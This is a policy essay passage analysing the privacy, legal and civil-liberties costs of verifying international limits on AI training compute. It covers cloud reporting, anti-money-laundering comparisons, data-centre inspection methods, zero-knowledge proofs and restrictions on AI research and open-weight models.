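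Companies might also claim that customers agreed to a search when they accepted the terms of service. One court held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive had consented in this way, while another held that an internet provider's right to access emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. Lu doubts that the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google amount to consent, because they leave customers in control of their data and give no notice that the company will monitor content for the police. But a third court found that sufficiently clear notice can count as consent, so a government could try to weaken customers' rights by making cloud companies rewrite their terms.

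Lu would therefore limit reports to transaction records and objective usage figures. (She also thinks that forcing companies to write decryption software would violate the First Amendment.) She concedes that regulators could do less with less information. The loss would be fairly small under the MIRI agreement, because its training limits are set in numbers of operations, which usage figures help to measure. It would be much larger under a rule like the 2024 draft, which required information about what a model could do.

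### European and international law

The Fourth Amendment offers little protection to many of the foreigners whom the American rules target. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Human rights treaties protect more people. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with anyone's privacy. The United States has ratified the covenant, but China has only signed it.

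Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may interfere with private life only under a clear law, for a legitimate purpose, and to the extent necessary in a democratic society. Article 8 has no general exception for data that a person has given to a company. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found that Slovenia had violated Article 8 when its police identified an internet user from an IP address without a court order. American courts have generally found no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address.

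Identity checks would probably survive a challenge at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the court upheld a law requiring phone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. It stressed that the data were limited and that the law controlled access to them. Reading encrypted content would be much harder to justify. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court ruled that Russia had violated Article 8, the right to respect for private life, by requiring Telegram to help decrypt users' messages.

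European judges thus draw the line in roughly the same place as Lu, but they would also demand safeguards for the records they allow. These protections help only people whose governments obey the court. Russia had left the convention by the time of the Telegram ruling, and China has never belonged to it.

### What banks' identity checks have achieved

Banks already operate a worldwide system of identity checks to stop money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets the standards, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Banks must identify their customers, watch their transactions and report suspicious ones to the government without telling the customer. The system shows that governments can agree on such duties and spread them almost everywhere, including to countries hostile to one another.

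Rules against financial crime produce a lot of paperwork. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated in 2023 that financial institutions worldwide spend $206 billion a year complying with such rules.

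Anti-money-laundering rules seem to achieve little for what they cost. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the authorities recover about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. On his figures, complying with the rules costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

Those figures are open to several objections. Nobody knows how much criminals earn, and banks would do some of the checking anyway to protect themselves from fraud. Recovered money is also a narrow measure of success, because it leaves out the criminals whom bank reports help to convict and those who give up because laundering has become too expensive. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018, in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, that governments had not gathered the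 evidence needed to tell whether the system reduces crime. In a survey that GAO published in 2020, however, an estimated 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in their investigations.

The FATF's 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its standards, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to act effectively on them. An AI regime could easily have the same problem, with most governments passing the required laws but few catching violators. As with chip tracking, it would also have little room for failure, since a single undetected customer could train a forbidden model.

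### False alarms

Banks file so many reports partly because violators are rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, ten of whom are secretly breaking the rules. Even excellent screening software, which catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, would flag all or nearly all of the ten violators along with about 10,000 innocent customers, so only about one in a thousand flagged customers would be guilty.

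Real banks have had similar experiences. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, reported in 2018 that 19 of them had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held at all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The reports are more useful than this rate suggests, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank.

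The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that when banks face heavy fines for failing to report, they protect themselves by reporting too much, which makes it harder for investigators to pick out the serious cases. The November chip rule creates a similar incentive, because suppliers risk punishment if they ignore a warning sign but lose only a sale if they treat an honest customer as suspect.

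Defenders of a monitoring regime can reply that AI is different because only a few customers use enough computing power to matter. The table applies the same error rates to 300 large customers.

| Customers | Violators | Violators flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Chance that a flagged customer is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 77% |
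| 300 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 25% |

This reply is strong because even if none of the 300 is a violator, officials would have to clear only three companies, which a small team could visit. The customers would mostly be large businesses with lawyers, so they could defend themselves far better than a person whose bank account has been frozen.

However, it works only while the threshold is high. A violator can split its work among several accounts to stay below the threshold, as money launderers do with cash deposits. It may not need to, because a company renting 700 H100s would be under the November threshold and, at the speed assumed earlier, could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six weeks.

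Better algorithms would also force the threshold down. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit of 750 H100s would have to drop to about nine within four years to give the same protection. Far more universities and small companies rent nine chips than rent 750, so the threshold would move back towards the first row of the table.

### Charities and dissidents

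Rules against money laundering have also hurt people other than those flagged by mistake. After the attacks of September 2001, the FATF told governments to stop terrorists from raising money through charities, and described non-profits as particularly vulnerable. Banks responded by avoiding them. The Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, found in 2017 that two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad had trouble with financial services, such as delayed transfers and closed accounts.

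Some governments used the FATF's standards against their critics. In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the transactions of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including investigative journalists and human rights groups. That December Turkey, citing its FATF obligations, passed a law that let the interior minister suspend non-profit staff facing terrorism charges. Indian authorities froze the bank accounts of Amnesty International's Indian branch in 2020 during a money-laundering investigation, and the branch stopped its work. Amnesty argued in *Weaponizing Counterterrorism* (2023) that India had exploited the FATF's standards to silence civil society.

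The FATF did respond, but its reforms came 15 to 22 years after the original standard. In 2016 it dropped the claim that non-profits were particularly vulnerable. In 2021 it opened a study of its standards' unintended consequences, and in 2023 it revised the standard on charities to require focused and proportionate measures. Its assessors can now mark a country down for burdening legitimate charities.

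Limiting checks to a few hundred customers would not prevent this kind of abuse. The Serbian officials chose their targets by name, and an accurate customer list would have served their purpose. The danger would be greatest if independent newspapers and opposition groups came to depend on rented AI, because a government could then cut off their computing power as India cut off Amnesty's money. The FATF could criticise its members without putting the system at risk, but a regime that depends on the continued cooperation of the United States and China would find it much harder to punish either for mistreating its own citizens.

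## Inspecting what data centres compute

Officials can learn from a customer list who rents computing power, but not what the customer does with it. The same chips can train a forbidden model one week and answer questions about tax returns the next. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors have to check what the chips are computing, which could reveal much more about people's private lives than counting chips does.

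Quantities are the easiest thing to check. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power, and how it is split between training and inference, among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

It is harder to confirm what a computation was for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors might do it. The working paper, written for the American research organisation RAND, draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Inspectors would have to establish that a data centre's declared work is what the operator says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared work there or elsewhere. The paper proposes three technical methods and three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies). It covers only projects that use thousands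 of AI chips for months, which leaves out nearly all universities and small companies.

### Security features on the chip

Many processors already have a feature called secure boot, which checks at start-up that their basic software carries an approved digital signature. A chip with a secret key in its hardware can also sign statements about what it is running. A monitoring regime would combine the two. The chip would start only software that both governments had approved, and that software would log a fingerprint of every program and model it ran, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would then compare the log with the operator's declaration.

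Inspectors would see program fingerprints, times and counts of operations. Model weights, training data and customers' requests could stay encrypted. But a fingerprint does not show what a program does, so someone would still have to examine the program, perhaps on a sealed computer that reports only whether the program follows the rules.

Baker and colleagues think that this method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but it requires both sides to trust the chip. China would have to believe that Nvidia's processors contained no hidden functions, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei's. In 2025 engineers still needed ways to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design and to identify what the chip was computing even when an operator disguised it. They also needed openly published security designs that leading chipmakers would adopt.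 Some existing chips might be too insecure to keep.

### Network taps

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing between chips in a data centre. Large models run on many chips at once, and during training those chips constantly exchange the adjustments they have calculated for the model's weights. Chips answering users' requests usually send much less data between racks. An inspector can therefore use the volume of traffic as evidence of whether chips are training a model or answering requests, without reading the data itself.

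A trusted computer would have to analyse the traffic itself to confirm exactly which job the chips did, looking for anything that the declared work could not explain. Both governments would vet the taps on this traffic. They could fit the taps to existing data centres, although the strongest versions need new hardware beside each chip. Baker and colleagues listed the analysis as an unsolved problem. Nobody had yet identified or designed suitable taps, or built the small computing clusters that both sides could guard and use for the analysis.

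Of the three methods, taps raise the most serious privacy concerns. Traffic between chips that are answering requests can contain the requests and the answers, or enough information to reconstruct them. Officials need not read any of this if the analysis happens inside a sealed room and only a verdict comes out, but if they can open the room, they can read whatever the tap has copied.

### Power meters and repeated work

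Inspectors could also measure a data centre's electricity use, estimate how much computing it did, and compare this with the declared total. At the speed assumed earlier, a data centre running 10,000 H100s for 30 days can perform about 10^25 operations. If inspectors estimate from the meter readings that the chips were busy throughout, but the declared jobs add up to only 6 × 10^24 operations, about 40% of the work is missing from the declaration.

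A power meter reveals nothing about a customer's data, but it is too crude to enforce the MIRI agreement on its own. An error of 10% in this example would be 10^24 operations, which is MIRI's entire limit for a training run. Inspectors would therefore also re-run a random sample of the declared work on chips they trust and check that they get the same results. Small rounding differences can make AI programs give different results each time they run, but this is fixable. The American company Thinking Machines reports that making its computations repeatable slows them by about 5%.

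The sample that inspectors re-run could be tiny. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to produce a 1,000-token answer. To pass off a training run of 10^24 operations as ordinary answers, an operator would need about five billion false records. The table shows how many of these false records inspectors would re-run, and how often they would re-run a request from someone who makes 20 a day.

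| Share of answers re-run | False records re-run | Re-runs of one person's requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 million | 7 a year |
| 1 in 1 million | 5,000 | 1 in about 140 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 50 | 1 in about 14,000 years |

In principle, inspectors could catch a large hidden training run while reading almost nobody's conversations. This assumes that re-running the recorded work exposes every false record, which researchers have not yet shown. In 2025 they still needed tests for code and data designed to fool the check, better estimates of how much power a given job should use, and tamper-proof cases for the servers.

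### How ready the tools are

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but expected that all three technical methods could still be defeated until engineers made substantial progress. More people now work on the problem. Over 100 researchers and engineers discussed it at a workshop in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by FAR.AI, a research organisation that co-hosted the event.

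The tools are not ready to use yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, similarly told Liron Shapira in October, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the United States lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped.

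Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, have since proposed a less ambitious scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each AI company would log all the chip time it uses and publish how much goes to research and how much to customers. In their example, a log entry for a customer's request gives an account identifier, the model and the number of tokens, but not the words. They argue that these logs alone could not reliably verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

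That might be good enough for their purpose, which is to slow research by moving computing power to customers. In their example, the share spent on improving AI capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, so a 6% error would not hide the difference. The same error would be far too large for enforcing MIRI's limit at a large company. A million H100s can perform about 10^27 operations in a month, and 6% of that is enough for 60 forbidden training runs.

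### The privacy of everything people ask an AI

The July 2026 critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the strongest privacy objection to Plan A. It argues that a government that can tap inference could read nearly everything, including its opponents' election plans if they use AI to write them. It compares this to giving officials access to every file on every computer, and asks whether such universal oversight has ever been justified.

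Plan A includes a privacy protection called zero data retention, under which an AI provider promises not to store users' requests or the answers. According to the critic, the plan would limit full zero data retention to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and allow it only for comparatively weak models. A probabilistic version, presumably one in which providers keep a random sample of requests, could cover another 100 million H100-equivalents. Up to 100 billion could run with no such protection.

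If the world ever had that much computing power, full protection would cover about one part in a million of it, and the probabilistic version 0.1%. At first the shares would be much larger, since the probabilistic version's 100 million H100s would be half of the computing power that the planners expect the world to have at the start of 2029. Even the smallest cap, 100,000 H100s, would allow a lot of ordinary conversation. Running the 100-billion-weight model described above at a tenth of the speed assumed earlier, those chips could process about 1,700 tokens a day for each of a billion users. That is enough for a short chat but far too little for AI agents that work all day on someone's business or campaign, so the critic is right about the future that the planners expect.

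*AI 2040* requires open research, so the taps would expose relatively few trade secrets. But this does not solve the privacy problem, because users' conversations would be the main thing left to hide, and research transparency gives nobody a reason to protect them.

The critic also expects governments to drop zero data retention but keep the rest of Plan A, because the plan has few ways to hold them to this promise to users. The US government loses little if the Chinese government reads Chinese citizens' conversations, and the reverse is also true. A reader generalised the argument, saying that the people who carry out any plan that avoids concentrating power would prefer a nearly identical plan that gives the power to them.

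One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be even worse under three of the four alternatives that *AI 2040* considers, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well if zero data retention covered a much larger share of inference and the plan dropped its ban on new open-weight models. He conceded that governments might abandon the privacy rules, but said they could do that under the other plans too.

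The sampling arithmetic supports his offer on zero data retention, because inspectors looking only for large training runs need to keep very few requests. That protection would be harder to extend if officials also wanted to catch people using AI to build weapons, because a single request can matter. One of the plan's authors accepted that if new open-weight models were allowed, terrorists would probably use them to engineer pandemics eventually, though he hoped that better defences would prevent the worst outcomes.

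Other defenders say the privacy people would lose is mostly gone already. One reader noted that the American government can in theory monitor conversations with any model that runs in a large company's data centre. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points to OpenAI's monitoring of its users and argues that only something like Plan A, with its zero data retention, would end it. But he concedes that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and ignore the parts of the plan that spread power.

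The comparison with today leaves out an important safeguard. Officials who want a stored conversation now have to ask the company for it, and the company can demand a legal reason or challenge the request in court. A provider that doesn't store conversations can't hand them over. With a tap, officials might not need to ask. The critic adds that open-weight models let companies run AI on servers they control, and let customers choose providers that specialise in privacy. Few people use these options, but they protect others as well, just as widespread encryption keeps its users from standing out as suspects.

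The most promising reply identifies someone with a reason to enforce the promise. The reader who compared Plan A with today's surveillance suggested that European governments would want to process state secrets on a European AI service, so each would check that the others were not spying on it. Private customers could use the same service. The critic doubted that the service would be open to foreigners. Without such an arrangement, users would have to rely on the goodwill of the government that controls the data centre. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, which defends the plan, accepts that greater government involvement is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects it to go badly.

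### Forcing companies to decrypt

Where customers hold the only encryption keys, a government could order cloud companies to build a way around the encryption. Lu argues that such an order would violate the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship.

Lu builds on cases in which American courts treated computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers the source code of encryption software, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise to keep customers' data confidential, and Lu sees the companies' encryption software as an expression of that promise. She argues that ordering them to write software that breaks the encryption would make them convey a message they reject. Courts would then allow the order only if it was narrowly tailored to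 a compelling government interest. She thinks a back door into every customer's data would fail that test, because very few customers are training dangerous models and those few could add their own encryption.

No court has settled whether ordering a company to write software is compelled speech. Apple raised this objection in 2016, when a judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI get past the security of a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the case ended without a ruling on the objection.

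Lu's argument has several weaknesses. *Junger* was about a professor who wanted to publish code, whereas a decryption tool would be an internal program that the public never reads. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that merely does a job, and Lu acknowledges that several legal scholars put encryption software in the second group. Her answer relies heavily on the companies' public promises, and that reasoning, taken far enough, would let any business escape a regulation by first advertising that it would never comply.

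Judges may also defer to the government on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though the Court assumed the First Amendment applied. Lu's argument about narrow tailoring would still be strong against a back door into all cloud data, but weaker against a rule for a few dozen of the largest data centres.

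A government could install its own network taps instead of compelling companies to write code. The compelled-speech argument would then hardly apply, and customers would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment or on encryption that keeps the tapped data unreadable.

### What happened to earlier government access

The history of the Clipper chip is weak evidence that hackers and hostile governments would exploit any back door, although Nvidia's security chief cited the chip when he warned of this. When the White House announced the chip in 1993, it planned to split each chip's decryption key between two government agencies, so that neither could listen alone. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. Few people bought the chip, and the plan collapsed. The episode mainly shows that officials can spend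 years on a monitoring system that its targets can avoid.

Wiretapping gives stronger evidence. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires telephone companies to design their networks to allow court-ordered wiretaps. Regulators extended it to broadband and internet telephone services in 2005. CALEA does not require companies to decrypt customers' messages when they lack the key.

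In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several telephone companies. That November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen call records, spied on the communications of a small number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

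The hackers exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, so the breach does not prove that CALEA let them in. Much of what they took was data that telephone companies keep anyway, and the wiretap systems gave them something extra to steal once they were inside. The danger is clearer in a Greek case from 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network, including the prime minister's, by secretly activating wiretap functions that Ericsson had built into its equipment.

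It is hard to estimate how often this happens, because successful spying can go undetected. Police have carried out many thousands of wiretaps without a known breach. But the known cases show that outsiders can turn a lawful access system against the people it is supposed to protect.

Data centres are easier to defend than telephone networks in one respect, because the largest ones are few and well guarded. Engineers could also limit how fast data can leave the inspectors' equipment. At 1,000 bits a second, a thief would need about 250 years to steal a model with a trillion weights, at eight bits each. But that rate would still allow about 1.8 million words of plain text to leave each day. The limit would therefore protect an AI company's model far better than it would protect a journalist's conversations.

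### Proving compliance without revealing the work

The safest way to protect private data is to build inspection systems that never reveal it. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 23 days and must show that it stayed under MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. Each chip counts its operations and signs the count with its secret key. The company keeps the counts private but publishes a fingerprint of them, so it cannot change them later.

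The company then gives the inspector a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This proof shows that the fingerprint belongs to 1,000 counts, each signed by a different registered chip, and that the counts add up to less than 10^24. After checking the proof by computer, the inspector knows that the recorded total was within the limit but not that it was 8 × 10^23, and learns nothing about the model or the data.

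Such a proof takes fairly little computing because it only has to add up numbers and check signatures. Proving that an AI model produced a particular answer can take a million times as much computing as producing the answer did. Random sampling would help here too. If a company had to prove only one answer in a billion, the proofs would add just 0.1% to its computing at that rate.

This approach answers the objection that inspectors must read people's data to enforce a limit on training. It also avoids the dispute over compelled decryption, which is why Lu recommends privacy-preserving technology. Governments might also accept it more readily, since they would not have to show each other their most valuable models.

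But a chip with a rigged counter would produce a valid proof of a false total, and the proof cannot cover unregistered chips. It also works only for rules that a computer can check. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, inspectors would have to test the model, although they might be able to do that on a sealed computer. Baker and colleagues point out that somebody also has to decide whether staying below a particular number of operations makes AI safe.

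The mathematics also does not prevent function creep. Officials who control the software updates could replace a system that proves a total with one that copies users' requests. Outside experts would need to be able to inspect each update, and companies would need the right to refuse any update that went beyond the agreement.

Governments may come under pressure to ask for more access even if they start with good intentions. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that stronger checks tend to expose more secrets, while limits on exposure leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more access. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1963 while negotiating a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors might also be spies. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington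 wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

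## Restricting research and questioning researchers

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because even perfect inspection of data centres would not stop better algorithms from making the same chips more productive. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady improvement. By an estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come without warning, perhaps from a branch of AI that hardly uses large data centres.

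They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but prefer them to monitoring home computers, which they consider morally undesirable even if it could be done. On this view, restricting a small group of specialists would spare everyone else from being monitored.

### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

The draft agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
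- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or get around the limits on operations
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Scientists could still work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, if the work did not bring general AI closer to superintelligence.

An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work if they let the division monitor it. Every member country would outlaw conducting, funding, teaching or publishing "banned" work. The division could revise these classes as the science changed. Each country would punish its own offenders and give scientists a secure way to report forbidden methods they discovered by accident. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments consider treating some deliberate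 attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity.

The number of people affected depends on how widely officials apply the rules. The table gives Scher and colleagues' rough estimates.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Researchers thought critical to the most advanced AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
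| Employees of the main chip and chip-equipment companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Their claim that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills fits the first three rows. But the draft also restricts chip research. The companies that do this research employ about a million people, though perhaps only a few thousand of them are crucial researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring these companies instead of individual engineers, because a small group could not build an advanced chip factory in secret.

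### Watching the researchers

American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or work in neighbouring fields. They would also track where these people work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Inspectors would examine the medium-sized training runs that remained legal, since an unfamiliar method in one of these runs could be a sign of banned research.

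A researcher's own government could send someone to the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect an American scientist from bullying by Chinese officials, but a Chinese scientist is unlikely to reveal a secret state project in front of a government representative. The Fifth Amendment would let American researchers refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them at home. It would not let them refuse out of fear of prosecution in China, since the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Balsys* (1998) that it does not cover prosecution by a foreign government.

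Baker and colleagues note in the RAND working paper that governments could start using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies soon, before engineers finish the chips and network taps. But the team is unsure how well these methods would work. A conspirator may lie convincingly in an interview, and countries have difficulty checking each other's intelligence findings. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

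A secret project is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each member independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 99% with 500 members but only 5% with five. Baker and colleagues have in mind large projects, which usually need a big staff, but a research ban would also have to catch much smaller groups. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might be able to develop an alternative kind of AI.

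To encourage whistleblowers, the draft would ban retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from coming forward, and offer asylum to them and their families. These promises would offer the least protection inside a government's own covert project, where whistleblowers are most needed. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him.

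Better lie detection would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. Current lie detectors would also accuse many innocent people. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of a workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest employees. More accurate technology would reduce false accusations but make abuse more tempting, because an interrogator who could reliably detect lies about algorithms could also ask about a scientist's political views.

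### Free speech and secret science

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about making nuclear weapons and producing the material for them. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless officials decide to release it. It can include ideas that private citizens work out for themselves. Scher and colleagues cite the act as a model for restricting AI research.

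The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment's rule against prior restraint, which means blocking publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lawyers often treat this phrase as the test for whether the government may block publication.

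The government passed that test once, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never held a security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. He accepted that he was restricting free speech, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the government may keep a private citizen's ideas secret, so the decision does not bind other judges.

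In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a graduate student named Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before putting the code for Snuffle, his encryption program, on the internet. In 1999 two of three appeals judges held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. They treated source code, the version of a program that people write and read, as a form of expression, as the judges in *Junger* did a year later. The rules also gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no proper way to challenge a refusal in court. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did, and *Bernstein* never became binding law.

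Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. (Aaron Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft.) They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train AI, because engineers read and discuss them, but probably does not protect a model's weights, which instruct a machine. They cite *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. But the judges expressly left that question open, so the case gives little guidance on weights.

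A ban on publishing AI research would therefore restrict the kind of expression that has the stronger claim to protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to presume such a ban unconstitutional, and they find no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative danger, even human extinction. A judge might accept a ban on a method that had already produced a dangerous AI in an experiment. But MIRI wants to stop research before anyone has trained such an AI, when the evidence would be weakest.

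They consider *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) more promising. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped activists from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist groups. The government did not have to show that the groups were about to attack. However, the Court stressed that the law covered only work done with or for those groups, and that the activists could still say whatever they liked on their own. A ban on publishing an algorithm anywhere would restrict far more speech.

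The government could avoid a prior restraint by prosecuting researchers after they publish, but a trial might reveal more of the secret. Mark and Scher say this is one reason American prosecutions for leaking nuclear data are so rare. Prosecution would also come too late to keep the algorithm secret. A treaty would not solve the legal problem either, because American courts do not allow treaties to override the Bill of Rights. China's government would face no comparable challenge in its own courts, so the legal difficulties would fall mainly on the democracies that joined.

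### Open-weight models and published research

Plan A would ban new open-weight models but require companies to publish more of their research. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls for the leading AI companies to make nearly all their code, documents and experiments public immediately. Weights and some training data would stay in guarded data centres, where anyone could pay to run experiments on the newest models.

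If Mark and Scher are right about weights, this arrangement fits the First Amendment better than MIRI's, because it would ban the less protected kind of publication and leave people free to publish algorithms. But Lu's compelled-speech argument could apply to companies forced to publish their code, and American law treats trade secrets as property, so the companies might demand compensation.

The planners have two main reasons for preferring published research to open weights. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that people can check training code and data for hidden agendas much more easily than weights, which are still "an uninterpretable pile of numbers". The second reason is that published research would help a covert project less than open weights would. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model takes relatively little computing power, but someone who has only the code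 must carry out the whole training run.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the planners present Plan A as close to mandatory open source while calling for a ban on open weights. He adds that forced publication would weaken property rights and discourage companies from inventing better algorithms. The planners reply that they want less algorithmic progress, because nobody can undo a discovery. This answers his point about incentives but not his objection to how they describe the plan. A reader questioned whether code would be more useful than weights, since many current methods for finding hidden behaviour in a model need only its weights. One of the planners then conceded that most of the training data would not be public, so people could not fully audit it themselves.

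The published research that the planners favor would also be of little use to people who want an AI that nobody else controls. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no company can change it or cut them off, but few could afford to train a model from a published recipe. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the ban "a genuine cost to freedom". He thinks the loss may be small, because recent open models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may not give their models away if training costs $10 billion by 2030. The planners hope people could instead choose among about ten companies in three to six countries by 2035. Alexander is less confident, because the US government could order foreign companies to block American users, and he expects the companies to obey.

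Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter in favour of open models in July 2026, according to Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander opposes spending political effort on an early ban. He expects governments to ban open models soon enough after the first serious attack that uses one, and thinks the models' defenders should have a chance to prove him wrong before then.

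China makes the best open-weight models, which Alexander estimates are about six months behind the leading closed ones. An American ban would therefore achieve little on its own. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its most advanced models because officials feared hackers would use them. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released comparable open models at about the same time.

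If Beijing helped, a ban on new open models would be much easier to enforce than a ban on ideas. Only a few companies can afford to train competitive models, and they need large data centres that inspectors would already be watching, so officials would not have to search anyone's computer. The ban would not cover existing models, which is sensible because people have already copied them worldwide.

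Governments could also restrict only the models they have reason to think are dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to releasing open weights. If courts decide that the First Amendment protects weights, such a system would be easier to defend than a complete ban, provided that officials followed clear standards, decided quickly and had to justify each refusal to a judge. Officials would also need to judge each model correctly before its release, since nobody can recall it afterward.

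### Could officials recognise forbidden research?

A research project's purpose is often a poor guide to what it will lead to. Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper mainly about machine translation. Under the MIRI agreement, an official reading a proposal for that work could reasonably have approved it as research on a particular use of AI. Safety research can also have results beyond its purpose. Researchers developed methods for training AI on human feedback partly to make it follow people's intentions, and those methods later helped make chatbots commercially successful.

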